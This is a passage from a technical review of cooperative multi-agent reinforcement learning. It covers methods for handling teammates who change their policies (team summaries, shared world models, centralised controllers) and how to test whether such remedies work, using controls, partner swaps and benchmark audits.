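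Without the bonus, the agents failed completely in the ablation tasks. Replacing it with a bonus for new observations, or removing the filter, also lowered returns. The results in these tasks therefore depend on exploration as much as on representing the team. SMPE also beat a version of LIAM that Kontogiannis and colleagues extended to several learners.

Two other methods train a summary on all agents' data and then have each agent infer it alone. *Distilling Collaborative Dynamics into Latent Space for Implicit Coordination* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects together. During training, a decoder reconstructs the whole team's future movements from one robot's state and that robot's summary. The robot infers the summary from its current observation only, because a longer history could predict so much by itself that the summary would contain too little about the team.

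*PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) addresses teams whose size varies. A central teacher compresses the active team into a few vectors and derives a separate context for each agent. Each agent learns to predict its context from its own history. The method achieved higher returns than its baselines on three benchmarks, including with team sizes it had not trained on.

### Imagining experience with the current team

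Unlike a model trained by one agent, a shared world model that receives the joint action can learn accurate transitions from old experience, because those transitions remain correct when teammates change their policies. The trainer can then generate imagined trials in which every agent acts according to its current policy. In the crate example, the model would learn from the mixed buffer that a joint push works 90% of the time. Combined with the partner's current p of 0.8, this gives the correct advantage of 0.42 for pushing.

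But an agent that trains on imagined states containing everyone's information may learn to depend on information it will lack when it acts alone. Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *MA-JEPA*, avoid this by giving each agent its own local world model. At each real step, this model combines two things:

- a summary of the agent's earlier internal states and actions
- an embedding of its current observation, which is a vector that a network computes from it

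The agent's policy receives the result as its state. During training, a joint predictor uses all agents' states and actions to predict the embedding of each agent's next observation. In imagined experience, the local model processes this prediction in place of the real embedding, so the policy receives the same kind of state as in real experience. The agents do not need the joint predictor or the central critic after training.

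The name refers to a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which learns by predicting embeddings instead of reconstructing full observations. The model therefore doesn't have to preserve details that matter only for reconstruction.

The next table gives win rates in per cent on eight StarCraft maps, averaged over up to three seeds. DMAWM is another world model for teams, and the last column shows the best of three methods without a world model.

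| Map | Training steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 31.3 |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 83.0 |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 20.7 |
| so_many_baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 77.0 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 100,000 | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 |
| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

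Both world models learned far more from this little experience than the other methods did. Neither is clearly better than the other, because DMAWM averages 85.8% over the eight maps and MA-JEPA 84.0%, and DMAWM's result on the corridor map varied enormously between seeds.

MA-JEPA was weakest relative to DMAWM on 3s_vs_4z, where units must repeatedly attack and retreat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that MA-JEPA's imagined sequences are too short to cover this pattern.

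Errors accumulate over longer sequences because each prediction builds on the last. Wang and Meger (2026), in *Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Joint State-Action Learned Embeddings*, found that three imagined steps worked better than one, two or ten. Their method, MMSA, learns an embedding of the state and joint action that predicts the next state's embedding. During training, it passes the imagined states to a QMIX-style mixing network. After training, each agent chooses actions from its own observations.

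Over five seeds, MMSA won 93% of battles on average in the original StarCraft benchmark, while three other team world models won between 45% and 63%. In the more random second version, it won 81%, the same as the best method without a world model. In a shorter run on the second version, removing MMSA's world model lowered the win rate to about 50%, and removing the embeddings lowered it further.

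*Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes a world model whose internal state has one part for the environment and another for teammates. An agent could then simulate the same situation with different partners. The paper reports no experiments. The model's training loss and its estimates at deployment both rely on observed teammate actions, so the design would have to change to work when those actions are hidden.

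### Treating the team as a single agent

If one controller chooses everyone's actions, there are no other learners to cause non-stationarity. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, take this approach with CMAT. A transformer network reads all the agents' observations and refines a "consensus" vector c over several steps, by default as many as there are agents. All agents then act at once, each using c and its own processed observation. The trainer applies ordinary single-agent PPO to the joint policy

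π(a | o) = Π_i π_i(a_i | o, c)

Here o contains everyone's observations. The clip applies to the joint probability ratio, so it limits how far the whole team's policy changes.

Over five seeds, CMAT did better than the methods it was compared with in most of nine StarCraft, robot-control and football tasks. After a further round of training, which also gave it extra experience, it did best in all nine. CMAT suits applications with a central dispatcher, such as ride-hailing. Agents that lose contact can't use it, because the network needs every agent's observations to compute c.

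Zhao and colleagues also argue that the consensus helps agents escape poor joint actions, because a bad result should count against an action only under the consensus that led to it. But c is a fixed function of the observations, so at any point in training each situation has only one consensus, and the agents draw their actions independently given that consensus. If both crate robots push with probability 0.2, making either push more often lowers the team's return at a rate of 0.12, so the gradient would move the consensus towards waiting, as it would for independent learners. Trying coordinated pushes more often would require a central controller to draw either the joint action or the consensus itself at random.

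### Which representations can keep learning

A representation that works when agents act alone may still be impossible to update without shared data. The table separates the two.

| Method | Data needed for training | Can agents act alone? | Can they update the representation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | Own experience and the shared reward | Yes | Yes |
| Niedziółka-Domański's model | Own experience and the shared reward | Yes | Yes |
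| Belief-I2Q | True states during random play, then own experience | Yes | No, but the policy can keep learning |
| SMPE | All agents' observations | Yes | No |
| MMSA | The state and all agents' observations and actions | Yes | No |
| MA-JEPA | All agents' observations and actions | Yes | No |
| CMAT | All agents' observations and actions | No | No |

If the teammates will stop learning before deployment, a summary or world model trained on everyone's data is the stronger choice, because it learns from information that a single agent has to guess. If they will keep learning while out of contact, a developer needs one of the first two methods or a relative of DAC. With DAC, it makes sense to start with few contexts and add more only if the decoder's predictions improve on new data, because each added context leaves less experience for the others.

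## Testing whether a remedy worked

To conclude that a remedy worked, an evaluator has to show that it reduced non-stationarity and that this reduction raised the team's score. The score could also rise for other reasons, because a new method often comes with a larger network, a memory of earlier observations or more careful tuning, any of which could help even a single agent in a fixed environment.

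If the remedy gives the agent a signal about its teammates, the evaluator can fit a dynamics model that takes the signal as an extra input to early data from a fixed probe, then test it on later data. In the earlier crate example, the outdated model had an error of 0.493 and the refitted one 0.202. If the models also receive the partner's true action, both have an error of 0.072, because a joint push works 90% of the time whatever the partner's policy. A good inferred signal should also bring the two errors close together.

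If the remedy slows teammates' updates, the return of a fixed probe policy should change less between checkpoints. Optimistic learners do not change the induced dynamics, so the evaluator should check whether their value estimates stay stable while teammates change.

### Four controls

The baseline is a well-tuned independent learner with the same algorithm, memory, experience and number of tuning trials as the method. The oracle is the same learner given the true values instead of the method's estimates. It should receive teammates' true actions when the method would receive its guesses. If the method infers the last step's actions, an oracle that sees the current ones has an advantage that no inference could match. Papoudakis and colleagues used both controls for LIAM, and gave their oracle the teammates' observations as well, because LIAM also estimates those.

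The shuffled control keeps the method intact but gives each signal to the wrong time step or agent. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes such a control for a small model that imitates language-model agents and receives vectors representing their earlier written reasoning. The researchers gave each agent another agent's vectors from the same date and round, then retrained the model with three seeds. When the model continued from its own predictions, the real vectors raised its score by about 2.2 points compared with no vectors, but the shuffled vectors raised it by 2.7. The correct content helped only when the model predicted a single step, where the real vectors led by 4.5 points.

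If the evaluator shuffles a crate partner's actions over the whole of training, the signal loses all connection with the partner. Shuffling only within short stretches of training breaks the match with individual trials but preserves how often the partner currently pushes. A method that performs as well with this local shuffle as without it has learned its teammates' tendencies, which a fingerprint might supply using fewer resources.

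Shuffling can also leave part of the true pattern intact by chance. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) shuffled agents' records of their peers, but 23 of the 120 records about peers with useful evidence went to another peer with useful evidence.

Replacing the signal with zeros is a cruder test, because it removes the input altogether and so can't separate the effect of the signal's content from the benefit of having an extra input. Doing this lowered performance on two StarCraft tasks in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Scalable Collaboration* (2024). It also helps to change the signal in a trained agent and see whether the agent acts differently. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) recommends such interventions because an informative message may have no effect on the agent that receives it.

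The capacity control has as many parameters as the method but lacks its signal. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports this check for PIP, a method that predicts where a partner will go and what it will do. Enlarging the baseline's memory network to match PIP's size lowered its mean reward, and training the baseline to predict the partner's location and action lowered it much further. Neither network size nor this form of extra training therefore explains PIP's gain, although the training's prediction targets differed somewhat from PIP's.

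### Calculating how much of the gap a method closes

The baseline and the oracle give the method's score a scale:

share of gap closed = (method − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

If the baseline wins 40% of games, the oracle 70% and the method 55%, the method closes half of the 30-point gap between the baseline and the oracle. The other two controls show whether the signal caused the improvement.

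| Baseline | Oracle | Method | Shuffled signal | Same size, no signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 41 | 40 | The signal closes half the gap |
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 54 | 41 | The extra input or training helps, but its content does not |
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 54 | 54 | The larger network accounts for the gain |
| 40 | 41 | 55 | 54 | 54 | The task does not test the problem |

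The share is much less certain than the scores. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, ten runs of each method give a 95% range of roughly 25% to 75% for the share in this example. With three runs, the range is about 4% to 96%. When the oracle barely beats the baseline, the evaluator should not calculate a share, because the measured gap between their scores, which is the denominator, is mostly noise.

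If an oracle doesn't improve performance, teammates' actions usually don't matter in the task. Similarly, when *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed a teammate predictor from a world model, performance often fell to zero on StarCraft maps with many agents but changed little in Cooperative Pong, where each agent mainly has to track the ball.

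The learner may also make poor use of what it has learned. With a partner at p = 0.2, a crate robot that learns from true joint actions still averages over them and waits. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif, Hajji and Shaikh, 2026) compared two ways of acting on the same kind of joint value table in a predator–prey grid world. On a 5×5 grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina, predators that took the joint action their table rated best needed 23.7 steps to make their captures, compared with 40.8 for predators that each averaged over the partner's actions. On an 8×8 grid, taking the top-rated joint action was 6% to 15% slower than averaging, probably because the predators had hardly ever tried that action.

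### Seeds, learning curves and stability

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs per method, 32 episodes at each evaluation, 95% confidence intervals and equal tuning budgets. The choice of tasks can also change the result. QMIX beat VDN across 14 StarCraft maps, but the two did equally well on a selection of six of those maps. An evaluator should therefore choose the tasks before seeing any results.

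Gorsane and colleagues take the best joint policy found during training and re-evaluate it on 320 episodes to get the headline score. This suits a developer who will deploy that policy, but it hides instability. A team that reaches 70% and then collapses to 40% gets the same score as one that stays at 70%. Researchers testing a remedy for non-stationarity should also report the score at the end of training and each run's largest drop from its earlier best.

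Averaging learning curves across runs can hide temporary collapses in performance. If each of ten runs usually wins 70% of games but drops to 20% for a tenth of training, and the drops come at different times, the average curve stays near 65%. Plotting the runs separately reveals the drops, although some of the movement will be sampling noise. A win rate measured over 32 episodes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the true rate is 55%. A steady curve can also mean that the team has settled on a poor joint action.

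A significant difference over ten seeds can come from a programming detail. In Atif, Atif and colleagues' experiments on an 8×8 grid, independent learners chose the first action on their list when several had the same value, while central learners chose among them at random. Games between independent teams ended sooner than games between central teams in five of six settings, but when both methods broke ties at random, games between central teams ended sooner in five of six. After 200,000 episodes, the agents beat random opponents but were still choosing mostly among untried actions, which often tied. The researchers recommend checking how much of the state and action space the agents have tried, and note that Gorsane and colleagues' protocol includes neither this check nor a random baseline.

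### Swapping partners

Changing an agent's partners can show what its performance depends on.

| Partners in the test | What the test isolates |
|---|---|
| Teammates from other runs of the same method | Conventions that only one team shares |
| Frozen teammates, while the agent learns | How well the agent learns when its induced dynamics are fixed |
| Learning teammates, while the agent learns | The added effect of teammates' changes |
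| Learning teammates, with the agent's networks fixed | Whether the signal alone lets the agent follow those changes |

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a standard way to do the first test. The researchers train several pairs that differ only in their random seed, then play every first agent with every second agent. The proportional loss is

loss = (D − O) / D

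where D is the average return of agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different runs. In three laser-tag maps, independent learners lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their return. They lost 0.3% in an apple-gathering game and 2.2% in a path-finding game, presumably because those games needed little coordination. Laser tag gives each agent its own points, so these figures may not carry over to teams with a shared reward.

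A large drop in reward when agents from separate training runs are paired does not prove that non-stationarity harmed training. If two robots earn a reward for both going left or both going right, one run may settle on left and another on right. Both teams succeed every time, but a pair with one robot from each run always fails. The drop matters only if the agents will have to work with new partners.

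A more direct test of a remedy compares it with the baseline twice, once with learning teammates and once with frozen ones. If the remedy leads by 15 points with learning teammates but by only 3 with frozen ones, 12 points of its lead depend on the teammates changing. If it leads by 14 points with frozen teammates, nearly all of its lead does not depend on those changes. The set-up is the same as in the freeze test for diagnosing unstable learning, but this test compares two methods.

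The frozen teammates should be reasonably competent. Learning partners become more skilled as well as harder to predict, so a comparison with untrained partners would make non-stationarity look helpful. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained with partners that either kept their initial policies or went on learning, with eight runs of each. The team's return improved by 1.63 with learning partners and 0.84 with fixed ones in a navigation task, and by 1.30 and 0.79 respectively in a flocking task.

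### Does independent PPO learn the game or its partners?

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested whether agents trained with independent PPO can work with an unfamiliar partner. Their environment, the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge, had two drones that chased moving targets and two observers that spotted targets for them. Drones used up charge as they moved and regained it by capturing targets. Drones and observers had different observations, actions and rewards.

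The researchers compared three ways of training:

- In IPPO, each agent learned its own policy for 3 million steps.
- In shared-parameter PPO, the drones used one policy and the observers another.
- In rotating policy training (RPT), each agent had three policies, which learned with PPO, deep Q-learning and A2C. The trainer picked one for each agent at random in every episode. Training lasted 9 million steps, so each policy received about 3 million, and the evaluation used the PPO policies.

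For the partner swap, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with a policy they had trained earlier using double deep Q-learning, an algorithm that none of the three schemes used. The other agents could not adapt their policies to the replacement. The table gives mean rewards and standard deviations.

| Training | Usual team | One unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-parameter PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
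| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| RPT | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO learned general coordination, because it did as well with the new partner and RPT's lead was not statistically significant. They suggest that changing teammates kept the agents from developing an "arbitrary handshake", a convention that works only with familiar partners. If so, non-stationarity made the agents more adaptable.

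The evidence for this is weak. RPT's mean with the new partner was 35% higher than IPPO's, and that difference may be real even though it isn't significant. The paper doesn't report how many training runs or evaluation episodes the figures cover. If the standard deviations measure variation between single episodes, each method would need about 215 episodes for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, even with no variation between training runs.

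The swap also replaced only one of the four agents, and every method's mean score rose afterwards, so a single partner may not have mattered much. Replacing an agent with one that acts at random would show how much the score depends on a single partner.

The study doesn't test its explanation either. The shared-parameter agents also trained with changing teammates, yet they did badly with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. A better test would train some IPPO agents with frozen teammates and others with teammates that are still learning, then pair both groups with the same new partner.

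### Success through brittle conventions

Independent PPO did much worse after a partner swap in the Prediction Game from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. Each of four agents chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and the shared reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. An agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The researchers trained agents with and without memory, including "blind" versions that received no observations, then replaced two of the four with scripted agents that repeat an action for a few steps before moving to the next.

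| Agents | Trained together | With two scripted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did almost as well as the others because the team had settled into fixed patterns that an agent could predict without looking. The scores after the swap are close to what we would expect if the agents relied entirely on these patterns. If there are four actions, as the description of the scripted agents implies, an agent that still predicts its one familiar partner and guesses at random for the other two would be right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50% of the time.

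The networks could have learned more than they did. When the researchers trained new agents alongside two scripted ones, whose cycles began at a random point in each episode, agents with memory learned to predict the scripted agents. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed.

A team that always stays together can safely rely on a convention, but its score then doesn't show that the agents can infer what their teammates do. Training a blind agent is therefore worth adding to the four controls, and it takes little extra work.

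The paper also reports signs of this problem in established benchmarks. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give hints about one another's cards, agents scored almost the same with or without memory. In MABrax, where several agents control parts of one robot, agents without memory did better, and blind agents still earned substantial returns in some versions. Memory did help in SMAX, a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft tasks, on maps from the second, more random StarCraft benchmark. All these experiments used IPPO without shared parameters.

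### A wider audit of benchmarks

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios, using ten seeds and tuning the agents separately for each scenario. A Dec-POMDP is the formal model of a cooperative task in which each agent acts on partial observations.

They tested whether memory raised returns and whether agents' behaviour was linked in three ways. For example, they measured how much agent i's private information helps to predict agent j's action using the conditional mutual information

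I( h_i, o_i ; a_j | h_j, o_j )

where h is an agent's history, o its current observation and a its action. This is zero if agent i's information adds nothing to what agent j's own history and observation reveal about j's action. The other two measures concern links between actions at the same step and the influence of one agent's past on another's next action. The researchers compared each measure with its value after shuffling each agent's actions within episodes.

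| Benchmark | Memory raises returns | Private information helps prediction | Same-step link | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, second version | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
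| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

For some of the tasks, Tessera and colleagues go too far in concluding that success on these benchmarks rarely requires agents to use history and private information as the theory assumes. Memory helped on every StarCraft map, including two on which Li and colleagues tested DAC, and in the particle world's landmark-covering task. Of the 21 scenarios where it didn't help, five were Overcooked layouts in which agents see everything. In Hanabi, Tessera and colleagues say their algorithms failed to make good use of memory, so a better algorithm might benefit from it.

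Positive results in the last three columns are weak evidence. A measure counts as meaningful if it exceeds the average of its shuffled copies in at least one training setup, and most scenarios had four setups. By chance alone, each setup would pass about half the time, and at least one of four independent setups would pass about 94% of the time. Negative results are more informative, though they apply only to what IPPO and MAPPO learned.

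One response to weak benchmarks is to generate tasks that provably require cooperation. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) does this in a grid world where an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. A solver confirms that every solution within a time limit involves such help.

The researchers trained five algorithms and tested them on new layouts. When cooperation was optional, whole teams succeeded in up to 78.8% of trials. When it was required, they succeeded in at most 0.4%, although on average up to 29% of individual agents reached an exit. Poor inference may explain the failures, but so may poor exploration or generalisation. Almost every team fails at tasks this hard, so we can't yet use them to tell a good remedy from a bad one.

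### Checklist of failure signs

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The score rises, but a dynamics model that receives the signal still goes out of date | The signal misses the teammates' changes, and the gain comes from something else |
| The oracle does no better than the baseline | Teammates' actions don't matter in the task, or the learner can't use them |
| A shuffled signal works as well as the real one | The extra input or training helps, but its content doesn't |
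| A network of the same size without the signal does as well | The method benefits from its larger network |
| The method's lead is as large with frozen teammates | The method improves learning in general |
| Blind agents score almost as well as the others | The task allows fixed conventions |
| The return falls sharply with partners from other runs | The team relies on conventions of its own |
| The best score is high but the final one is low | Teammates are still changing, or the optimiser is unstable |
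| The curve is steady but the score is low | The agents have settled on a poor joint action, or their updates are too small |
| Inference is accurate early in training but gets worse | Teammates now behave differently from those in the inference network's training data |
| Individual rewards rise but the team rarely succeeds | Agents complete their own parts without helping one another |
| The ranking changes with the seeds, maps or tie-breaking rule | There are too few runs, the task selection is biased, or the implementations differ |
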